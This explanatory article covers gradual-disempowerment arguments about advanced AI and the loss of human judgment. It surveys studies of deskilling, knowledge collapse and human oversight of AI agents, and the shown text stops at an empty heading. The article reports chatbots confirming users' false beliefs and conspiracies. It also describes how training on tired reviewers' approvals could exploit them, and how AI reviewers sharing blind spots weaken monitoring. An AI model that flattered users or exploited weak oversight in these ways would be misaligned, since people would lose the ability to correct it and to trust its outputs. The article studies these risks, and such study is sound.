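# Loss of independent human judgment in gradual disempowerment arguments about advanced AI

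## What is gradual disempowerment, and where does human judgment come into it?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could permanently lose influence over its economy, culture and states through many small transfers of work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), without a machine suddenly seizing power. Six researchers, among them Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, circulated the argument in January 2025 and presented a peer-reviewed version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. By October 2026 it had reached a general audience. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". Part of the argument is that people who hand over enough of their thinking may lose the ability to judge whether the handover is going well.

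Most earlier work on catastrophic AI risk assumed a more sudden loss of control. In the usual takeover story, an AI system acquires goals that its makers did not intend, hides them, and eventually becomes capable enough to overpower any opposition. The defences against this are training systems to be honest and testing them for dangerous abilities before release. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a path on which those defences could work and humanity could still be disempowered. This path requires no abrupt jump in capability, and each system may look aligned. An aligned AI does what the people it serves want, so the term means little until we specify who those people are. An AI can serve a company's owners faithfully while customers, staff and voters lose influence.

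*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses this scenario alongside a 2024 analysis by Bales, who distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Bales was writing about AI takeover, but people could suffer incapacitation or disenfranchisement even if no AI system tried to dominate them.

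Disempowerment has to be permanent, so dependence on machines is not enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) locates the existential danger in the permanent loss of any realistic way to change the arrangement. A society that automates its tax office but could take the work back has not suffered that loss.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims, which form a chain:

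1. Large social systems such as economies and governments currently serve human preferences fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' own need for human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both supports weaken, and the systems drift away from what people want.
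4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems act on one another, so drift in one worsens drift in the rest. Wealth buys political influence, for instance, and political influence protects wealth.
6. Enough drift in several systems at once would leave people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and the loss would be effectively irreversible.

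The argument depends largely on the distinction between explicit alignment, which people maintain through deliberate acts, and implicit alignment, which arises because institutions need people. A state that depends on income tax and staffs its offices and army with its own citizens has reason to keep them healthy, educated and tolerably content even in years without an election, because idle or rebellious people pay no tax, and clerks and soldiers can refuse orders. A state that depends on oil revenue needs far fewer of its people. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and many of their governments have found that they can neglect or repress citizens with few consequences. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put every state in a similar position, with automated firms supplying the revenue and automated systems doing the administration and policing. Elections might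 continue, but citizens would have less leverage over the state because it would no longer depend as much on their taxes and labor.

The analogy has its exceptions. Norway had solid democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, which suggests that explicit alignment can hold up when a government has another source of money. (It is not a clean test, since Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work.)

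### Where judgment enters

Independent judgment here means the ability to form and test a belief or decision on grounds one can assess oneself, including being able to tell when an adviser is wrong. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judgment as a loop in which people check claims against evidence, encounter counterexamples and revise. Someone who receives a finished answer skips this loop, even if the answer is correct. Independent judgment is part of a wider epistemic capacity, the ability of a person or society to find out what is true and correct its mistakes.

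The 2025 paper covers the economy, culture and states. It does not treat knowledge and reasoning as a separate system, so its claims about judgment are spread across all three discussions.

In the economy, deskilling can start before AI takes anyone's job. Deskilling means that people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work. It can start early because students, schools and employers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to replace. Markets may also become too fast and complex for people to follow. A shareholder would then have no way of knowing whether the business she partly owned was acting in her interest.

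Societies learn to resist manipulation, as newspaper readers learned to discount advertisements, but this takes years. AI systems that produce cultural content and observe how people respond could find and exploit human biases faster than the public learns to resist.

Legislation may become so complex that politicians turn to AI to learn what the law is. A minister who adopts an AI's conclusion because the AI gave it, without assessing the reasons, is practising deference. She is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The people who review AI systems may also need AI to do it. Oversight means monitoring a system with the ability to detect its errors and to correct, override or stop it. A reviewer who cannot read the evidence without a second AI has to trust that AI to help detect the first one's errors.

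The point about skills is ordinary economics, because people train less for work they do not expect to have. The argument about how quickly manipulation and resistance to it develop is much more speculative, since Kulveit and colleagues estimate neither speed. Experiments can test whether people who use AI make worse judgments, and researchers have since run many.

### Influence without judgment, and the reverse

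People can lose influence without losing judgment, and the reverse can also happen. A dismissed civil servant may see where a policy went wrong but have no way to change it. A voter may keep every political right but vote as an AI assistant recommends, unable to say why. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares this loss of judgment with representative government. Citizens can delegate lawmaking and still govern themselves, but if they lose all capacity to understand, criticise or replace their representatives, they have a democracy "only in name". The paper does not require everyone to be an expert, as long as some people can build AI systems, others can interpret them, those affected can challenge the results, and institutions can revise them. A society can therefore keep its judgment even if most of its members defer on most subjects, as they already do to doctors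 and engineers.

A formal model helps to show where the line runs. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, imagines an AI that can only give advice, and tracks the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows it. Call that fraction ε. After each exchange it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If both stay constant, ε settles at η/(η + δ). Messages that close a tenth of the remaining gap each time, against fading of a twentieth, bring the person to follow the advice two-thirds of the time. Oberman proves that as ε rises, the outcomes a person can secure by their own choices, whatever the AI recommends, never improve and may get worse, provided that the AI could recommend anything the person might have done anyway.

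In the driving directions illustration, the assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later she cannot reconstruct the route alone. She has lost influence, with her "goals intact and hands tied", as Oberman puts it. She has also lost her sense of direction, but the model doesn't measure that loss because its baseline is a driver whose unaided skill never fades. Oberman lists this as a limitation and leaves for later work the case in which the AI changes what she wants.

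In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, use the term situational disempowerment for the state of a person who holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not their own, or acts against their own values. They reasonably distinguish this from deference, since someone who defers to a sound adviser may do none of the three. They also explain how disempowered individuals could affect society. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams work faster but their output reflects their human members' values less and less, economically and culturally important work could drift from human values while people still nominally do it.

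### Why people might fail to stop it

The loss of human judgment is central to the reply to one objection to gradual disempowerment arguments, which is that a slow catastrophe leaves time to react. According to this objection, human owners could redirect their companies, voters could dismiss governments whose automated agencies did obvious harm, and consumers could reject culture that disgusted them. The reply is that the people who are supposed to notice the harm would have been losing their ability to notice it, and that they would be assessing each new delegation to AI with help from the systems under assessment.

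But gradual disempowerment could also happen without any loss of judgment, because people can recognise a harm and still not stop it. A chief executive may see that her firm is doing damage and carry on because rivals doing the same would take her business if she stopped. Governments have understood climate change for decades without acting on the scale that their own scientific advisers recommend. Someone who doubts that AI weakens human judgment can therefore still accept the argument for gradual disempowerment. But those who think governments can restrain competition when they see the need will look to the loss of judgment to explain why governments would fail to see it.

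Some sceptics accept both answers but expect power to become concentrated among a few people instead. On this view, shareholders would still collect the profits and know what they wanted to buy with them. Most people would lose influence, while an elite would keep both its influence and enough judgment to use it. People also disagree about whether trustworthy AI advisers would raise the alarm on everyone's behalf, a dispute that depends on whether those who heard the warning could assess it.

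### Does the decline come first or later?

The weakening of human abilities appears at several points in the 2025 paper, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, makes it a step in the causal chain. Sahoo describes a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, where media systems that reward attention push governments towards visible crises. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more to AI. Delegation erodes the capacity to deliberate, and once that capacity is gone, nobody can contest the decisions, even though citizens still vote and legislatures still pass budgets.

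Sahoo expresses this as an equation for institutional capacity, the ability to contest and modify what the AI recommends. Each year an institution keeps the fraction 1 − δD − α of its capacity, where D is the share of decisions it delegates, δ is the rate of loss from delegation, and α is a further loss that applies when the capacity goes unused. Lower capacity leads to more delegation. With δ at 8% and α at 9%, an institution that delegates everything and stops using its own expertise loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. Sahoo's simulations reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years at those rates, 40 to 50 years at the slowest rates tried, and 8 to 12 years at the fastest.

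The appearance of a threshold in all three runs is weaker evidence of robustness than Sahoo takes it to be. The equation has no term for relearning, so capacity can stay level or fall but cannot rise, and any steady loss will eventually bring it below any threshold. The rates come largely from research on outsourcing, privatisation and forgetting in organisations. The one historical test follows US federal spending on prevention, which by Sahoo's count fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. This test tracks only budgets in a single country, and Sahoo acknowledges that the case is narrow and the rates are uncertain. The model also does not separate judgment from influence, because its measure of capacity includes social standing as well as expertise. The model is useful for setting out the loop clearly enough for others to test.

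Sahoo assumes that institutions start out in working order. A rival version of the argument, from August 2026, rejects both that assumption and the 2025 paper's opening claim that social systems serve people fairly well. On this account, public reasoning had declined before AI arrived, and a public already less able to scrutinise its institutions delegates sooner and with less resistance. The evidence comes from the United States, where the share of adults at the lowest levels of literacy in an international survey of adult skills rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

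The literacy figures are worrying, though literacy is only a rough indicator of judgment. The policy findings are about the public's influence rather than its judgment, and even a well-informed public could have lost those contests. If the earlier decline is real, the danger is more urgent, but AI's contribution is also harder to isolate, because some of any future decline would have happened without AI.

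### The sociological objection

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual disempowerment scenarios underspecify their social mechanisms. Kulveit and colleagues, in this reading, describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat the public as onlookers. Real societies interpret a new technology, argue over it and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 with limits on AI among their demands. Because countries also have different institutions, Jedlička thinks disempowerment is unlikely to unfold the same way worldwide, and expects several different paths, some involving backlash and open conflict.

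This is a serious criticism of the economic side of the argument. People notice when they lose their jobs, and they don't need fine judgment to resist. Jedlička points out that what the public blames for layoffs matters more politically than what caused them. Anger at AI can slow its spread just as effectively when people are wrong about the cause.

This objection has less force against the steps about judgment. Jedlička counts reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that one perceives to be under threat, among the brakes on disempowerment. But advice that anyone may ignore doesn't threaten any freedom that a person would notice, and the driver who has forgotten the route has no grievance to organise around. Interpretation also requires judgment, so if people increasingly ask AI what to think about AI, the proposed brake depends on the very ability that may be weakening. The claim that Kulveit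 and colleagues allow only for reinforcing feedback is also not quite right, because their account of culture includes a public that learns to resist manipulation, although they expect it to learn too slowly.

Jedlička's request for mechanisms is a stronger objection. The 2025 paper doesn't specify how much expertise a society can lose before it can no longer check its advisers, or how quickly it could train new experts. National differences also matter, because a country that kept its human auditors and engineers would give others something to compare themselves with, and perhaps people to learn from. The historical cases are weaker evidence than they seem, since machine-breaking had mostly short-lived effects and Jedlička offers the analogies as heuristics. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

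### Measuring disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track gradual disempowerment while people can still act on the results. For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the extent to which AI makes major corporate decisions. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed material produced mainly by AI, and how much people's relationships involve AI. For states, they would track AI's role in lawmaking, the courts and the security services. They would also use the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can still understand it.

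Most of these quantities describe influence. Of these, legislative complexity comes closest to measuring judgment, but it is a property of the statutes, and a society could have simple laws that nobody reads. Sahoo's list of indicators includes a closer measure, which is how often officials challenge an AI's recommendations. That figure is ambiguous, because it will fall if officials lose the ability to find mistakes and also if the AI makes fewer mistakes. Distinguishing between these causes requires a trial in which the experimenter already knows that the AI is wrong.

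## Does relying on AI weaken people's judgment?

Researchers have looked for weakened judgment in what people ask chatbots to decide for them and in how well people work without AI. In the largest study of the first kind, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used one AI model to screen out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and another to rate the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

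The ratings covered three kinds of distortion. A chatbot may distort a woman's beliefs, for example by agreeing that her colleagues are spying on her. It may distort her value judgments if she asks whether her partner is a bad person and adopts its answer. It may distort her actions if it writes a break-up message that doesn't say what she wanted to say and she sends it unchanged.

A transcript usually ends before anyone can tell whether harm followed, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could have led to a distortion. They counted actual distortion only where the user gave some sign of it, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message ("it wasn't me").

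They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs of actual distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and of actual distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of actual distorted value judgments, though people may not notice these or may not report them to a chatbot. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development.

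These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to say that its advice went wrong. On the other hand, the AI that rated the conversations had access only to what the user had typed, so it could not check whether the colleagues really were spying. People also take bad advice from friends and horoscopes, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude left its users with worse judgment than they would otherwise have had.

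### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favorably than average. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that users had adopted a false belief, but below average where there were signs that they had acted against their own values, often because they regretted it.

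That last result is the most worrying for judgment, because people who could tell that a chatbot had misled them would presumably not reward it. It also matters for training, because developers often use a preference model, which scores possible replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, choosing the replies that Anthropic's preference model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This kind of training may not create the problem, but it doesn't reliably remove it.

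In the same rated interactions, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. *Who's in Charge?* does not establish the cause. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A shift towards riskier topics can't be the whole explanation, because the share rose within those topics too.

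### Deskilling, deference and disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues hold that neither deskilling nor deference is harmful in itself. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation still knows where she is. In their view, deskilling disempowers people only when they needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on it.

Disempowerment can also occur without either of the others. Users who came to believe in a conspiracy may not have lost any skill, and many of them steered the conversation toward it themselves. In the most common pattern, the user asked for confirmation, the chatbot gave it, and the user built a larger theory on that confirmation.

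Distorted judgment could contribute to gradual disempowerment if it causes the work of human-AI teams to drift from their members' values. Small distortions might also accumulate, since someone who acts on a false belief can end up in circumstances she would never have chosen. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the study could not test it because it looked only at single conversations.

If only some lost skills matter, the ones to worry about are those people use to notice when something is wrong. Researchers have tested two of them: finding growths in the bowel and errors in code.

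### Doctors working without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients examined without AI.

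A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find. The association remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

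The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it is by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already deteriorated. A change in the patients would produce the same pattern.

A longer and larger trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the AI was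 removed. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so AI may make doctors less attentive only while they keep using it, without any lasting effect on their skill. But the Norwegian result is imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one.

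Another colonoscopy study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own, though it included only six doctors. A 2026 review of clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, so there is little support for a general claim that AI makes doctors worse.

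### Learning a skill with AI help

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the kind of skill that experienced doctors could lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a package of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

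The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and explain why. That ability is close to the definition of independent judgment, which makes the study relevant here. But the trial was small, with 26 people in each group according to the software publication Engineer's Codex. Participants also took the test soon after first encountering the library, and those who did badly might have caught up within a month.

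For longer periods, the evidence is mixed. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe who used AI, so he inferred it from a pattern in their practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries to fix errors. After the release of ChatGPT, ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a rating gain that was smaller by about 6% of the average gain.

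Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no significant slowdown. Among recent entrants to the main university contest, a greater shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence was borderline. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise and exclude those who use it instead of practising. This is plausible, but the pattern may have causes other than AI, and its start did not clearly coincide with the release of ChatGPT or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

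Yao notes that Shen and Tamkin's programmers divided in a similar way. Those who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code scored far lower. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the first group may have been more eager to learn.

Prior expertise may be another part of the explanation. David Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms access to AI for three months. According to the newsletter The Signal, those lawyers then outperformed the others by 0.32 standard deviations on a task without AI, enough to move a typical lawyer to about the 63rd percentile. But the benefit went to senior lawyers. Junior lawyers did no better on average, and more of them did either well or badly. Perhaps people need to know a subject before they can learn from an AI's work on it.

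A study of law students is a partial counterexample. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reported that upper-level students who used AI early in a project benefited even after they lost access to it. But the tasks were more structured than much legal work, and Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) warned that AI could be counterproductive when it replaces careful reasoning altogether.

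### How good advice could drain shared knowledge

All these studies test individuals, and a group can lose knowledge even while each member does better. Yao describes work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made each person more accurate but made people's answers more alike. People gave up some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked, and groups working with AI became far less effective than groups without it.

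*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models mathematically how this might happen across a community. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge. For instance, a programmer who works out a rare bug may post the solution online. She benefits from fixing her own system, but almost all the benefit of the post goes to others, so she has little reason to work harder for their sake.

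The model measures both kinds of knowledge by their precision, which is higher when estimates tend to fall closer to the truth. Call the precision of general knowledge X and that of case knowledge Y, and let G be the probability that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to be useful. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are close enough. A person who puts in effort e can then expect a payoff of

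G(X)G(Y) − e^α/α

The second term is the cost of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that cost rises. Case knowledge has three sources:

Y = p + ae + τ

Here p is what the person already knows, ae is what she learns through effort, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. She keeps working until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

a·G(X)·g(Y) = e^(α−1)

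The function g is the improvement in G from a little more precision, and it shrinks as Y grows. More accurate advice therefore reduces effort, because she already knows most of what she would have found out. Less general knowledge also reduces effort, because case knowledge is worth less without it. The last equation gives the general knowledge that the next cohort inherits:

1/X′ = 1/(X + be) + s

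The term *be* is what everyone's effort adds to general knowledge, and *s* is the rate at which a changing world makes old knowledge obsolete. Better AI advice lowers people's effort, which leaves the next cohort with less general knowledge and therefore less reason to make an effort.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if α is below 5/4, there is a threshold for the accuracy of advice. General knowledge falls towards zero from any starting point when accuracy is above the threshold, but a community that starts with enough knowledge keeps much of it when accuracy is below. If α is above 5/4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but no finite level of accuracy makes it fall towards zero.

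The run below uses invented numbers for illustration: α = 1.2, p = 1, a = 4, b = 30 and s = 0.1. The community starts at its stable level without AI, then gets advice with a precision of τ = 3.

| Cohort | General estimate close enough | Case estimate close enough | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 96% | 77% | 74% |
| First with AI | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| 5 cohorts later | 76% | 95% | 72% |
| 10 cohorts later | 63% | 95% | 60% |
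| 20 cohorts later | 50% | 95% | 47% |

The first cohort gains a great deal. Five cohorts later, people make worse decisions than they did before AI, even though the advice about their own cases is as good as ever. With weaker advice (τ = 0.5), there is no collapse. General estimates settle at 89%, and people get both the general estimate and their own case right 71% of the time. That is slightly less often than before AI, but it takes less than a third of the effort.

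### How far to trust the model

An obvious objection to the model is that it assumes everyone in a cohort is identical and lives for only one period. It leaves out a curious minority, researchers whose job is to produce general knowledge, and older experts who train newcomers. The studies of lawyers and programmers suggest that real people respond to AI very differently, and a community may need only some of its members to keep learning.

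Older workers who trained without AI would slow the decline, but they could also hide it. The Polish doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they had learned their trade long before they used the AI. If their successors never learned to work unaided, a hospital might not find out until the older doctors retired.

Complete collapse also requires people to be very sensitive to incentives. α must be below 5/4, which means that a 1% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 4%. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how sensitive people actually are, and they point out that rules such as minimum years of medical training make effort less sensitive. Complete collapse is therefore much less convincing than the milder result that better advice can reduce what a community knows.

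In the basic model, AI also contributes no general knowledge of its own, which is a poor assumption in fields such as mathematics, where software can check an AI's results. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow for such contributions, general knowledge never falls to zero, and people make more effort because they have more to build on. But more accurate personal advice lowers both general knowledge and effort even then. So the model still implies, most awkwardly, that beyond a certain level of accuracy, a regulator could improve long-run welfare by making AI advice less accurate.

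Some evidence supports the first step of the loop. Activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to generative AI instead. But fewer public answers do not prove that programmers collectively know less, since they may be learning in other ways.

Nobody has yet measured a loss of judgment across a whole society or shown that such a loss would be irreversible. The Norwegian trial tested whether doctors could work without AI after a period of using it, but those doctors had learned the skill beforehand and still had colleagues who had it. The loss would be permanent only if too few people in a society had ever learned the skill for it to be passed on, which would be much harder to observe in a trial.

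## Can people who defer to AI still oversee it?

A hospital whose younger doctors never learned to work unaided would also struggle to check the AI that does the work for them. Three claims turn this into a general argument:

1. Overseeing a system requires an ability to detect its errors without relying on the system itself.
2. People keep that ability by practising the work.
3. People who defer to the system stop practising.

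If all three claims are true, people who defer to AI for long enough can no longer oversee it, even if they still sign every approval. The studies of doctors and programmers give only mixed support to the claim about practice, but the argument has a long history in other industries.

### From control rooms to AI agents

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of how automation can erode the skills people need to take over from it. Engineers automated what they could in industrial plants and left the operator to watch the machines and take over when they failed. But an operator who only watches loses the skill needed to take over, and a failing plant takes more skill to run than one that is working normally. Bainbridge also pointed out that the plants of her day were relying on skills many operators had gained by running them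 by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

She also noticed a difficulty that practice cannot fix. If a company gives a decision to a computer because the computer makes it better and faster than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that each decision is right, only that it looks acceptable.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. A programmer who uses an agent has to approve its actions as it works. After dozens of requests, she stops reading them closely, a habit known as approval fatigue. If she tries to read everything, the agent produces plans, reasoning and code faster than she can follow. She also usually sees its proposal before forming her own view, which, along with automation bias, makes her more likely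 to agree with it. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Lost skill makes oversight worse, but even skilled reviewers miss things when they tire of approving actions or have too many to check. An excellent engineer who has to approve 400 actions in an afternoon will miss things even on her first day in the job, before her skills could have declined. Shorter queues would help her but would do little for someone who can no longer recognise a mistake.

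The paper's most novel argument is that training may weaken human review. Developers often train AI on human approval, and they judge agents partly by how often users object. But a tired reviewer tends to approve work that sounds fluent. If developers count those approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and these make later reviewers less careful. Mitchell and colleagues write that the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel".

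They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. Results from Sharma and colleagues give it mixed support, since users liked potentially disempowering conversations but Anthropic's preference model did not clearly favour them.

### Remedies and their costs

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for the developers who build agents and others for the organisations that use them.

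| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work, and the reviewer sees all the changes together |
| Monitoring | Managers plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
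| Role design | Nobody reviews work that they would benefit from approving |

Planted errors avoid the ambiguity in Sahoo's count of how often officials challenge an AI, because the manager knows there was an error to find. But managers can only plant the kinds of mistake they have thought of. The method is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the results to decide whom to dismiss.

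Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Employers may dislike such measures too. A firm that has its engineers write code by hand one day a week pays for it every week, but benefits only on the rare day when an AI agent fails badly and someone has to understand why.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to several groups who would skip the remedies, including optimists who expect users to adapt to agents as they learned to be careful with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan she has to keep in her head. They add that agents are improving too quickly for habits to catch up. The difference between searching and authorising is real, but the evidence that people are failing to adapt is weaker, since much of it consists of developers'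 accounts of their own experience and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays.

Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but readers need judgment to use an explanation, and a fluent one can increase their trust in a wrong answer. A better interface also won't prevent fatigue after a six-hour session.

A more radical view is that aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that users want conflicting things, and that training on people's preferences cannot replace oversight if people prefer answers that make them less vigilant. These are good reasons not to stop checking today, but they do not settle what people should do if they later have strong evidence that an AI is trustworthy.

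### How far the laboratories have gone

AI companies are an important case because the systems their staff oversee also help build the next ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, although AI wrote most of its production code.

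The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that one company delegates more than the other. They also count people's involvement without measuring its quality. An engineer who asks for a clearer file name but misses a subtle flaw in a change has contributed to it, just as one who finds the flaw has. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings from its own models, so it has delegated part of the measuring too.

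### Relying on what nobody can check

Overseers don't always need to be able to find errors themselves. In mathematics, people can rely on a result they could never have verified. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could not vouch for all of it. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof in a formal language so that a computer could check that every step followed from the rules, and they finished in 2014. Anyone who trusts the checking software no longer has to trust Hales or understand his proof, and the same would be true if an AI had written it.

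Someone must still judge whether the computer has checked the right statement. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of names and proves that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returned an empty list would meet that standard too. The customer also wanted to keep all the names, but the proof checker cannot detect that she forgot to ask for this.

Machine-checked proofs greatly reduce how much people have to judge for themselves, because they need to check only the statement, which may fill a few lines, and not the proof, which may fill thousands of pages. Such proofs would help less with most of the decisions in gradual disempowerment arguments, because nobody knows how to write a claim like "this tax law serves the citizens" as a theorem.

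Where there is no proof, one AI can review another's work. Kulveit and colleagues noted that overseers might need such help, but how much it helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI makes 500 errors. A reviewer that catches 80% of them misses 100. But if the reviewer shares the AI's blind spots on half of the errors, perhaps because both learned from similar data, it misses all 250 of those. If it catches 80% of the rest, it misses another 50, for a total of 300.

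A second reviewer with the same blind spots would catch at most the 50 visible errors that the first one missed, and no number of such reviewers could bring the number of missed errors below 250. A person who finds only 30% of errors, but whose misses are independent of the AI's, would catch about 90 of the 300. A mediocre human reviewer can therefore add more than another good AI, but she adds nothing if she defers to the AI reviewer's verdict instead of looking for herself.

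An AI built by different people using different methods might review another AI's work as independently as a human could, and keep doing so for longer. So oversight may not require every human overseer to be an expert. But someone still has to find out whether the reviewers share blind spots, which is hard without another way to discover errors they all missed.

### Would honest advisers raise the alarm?

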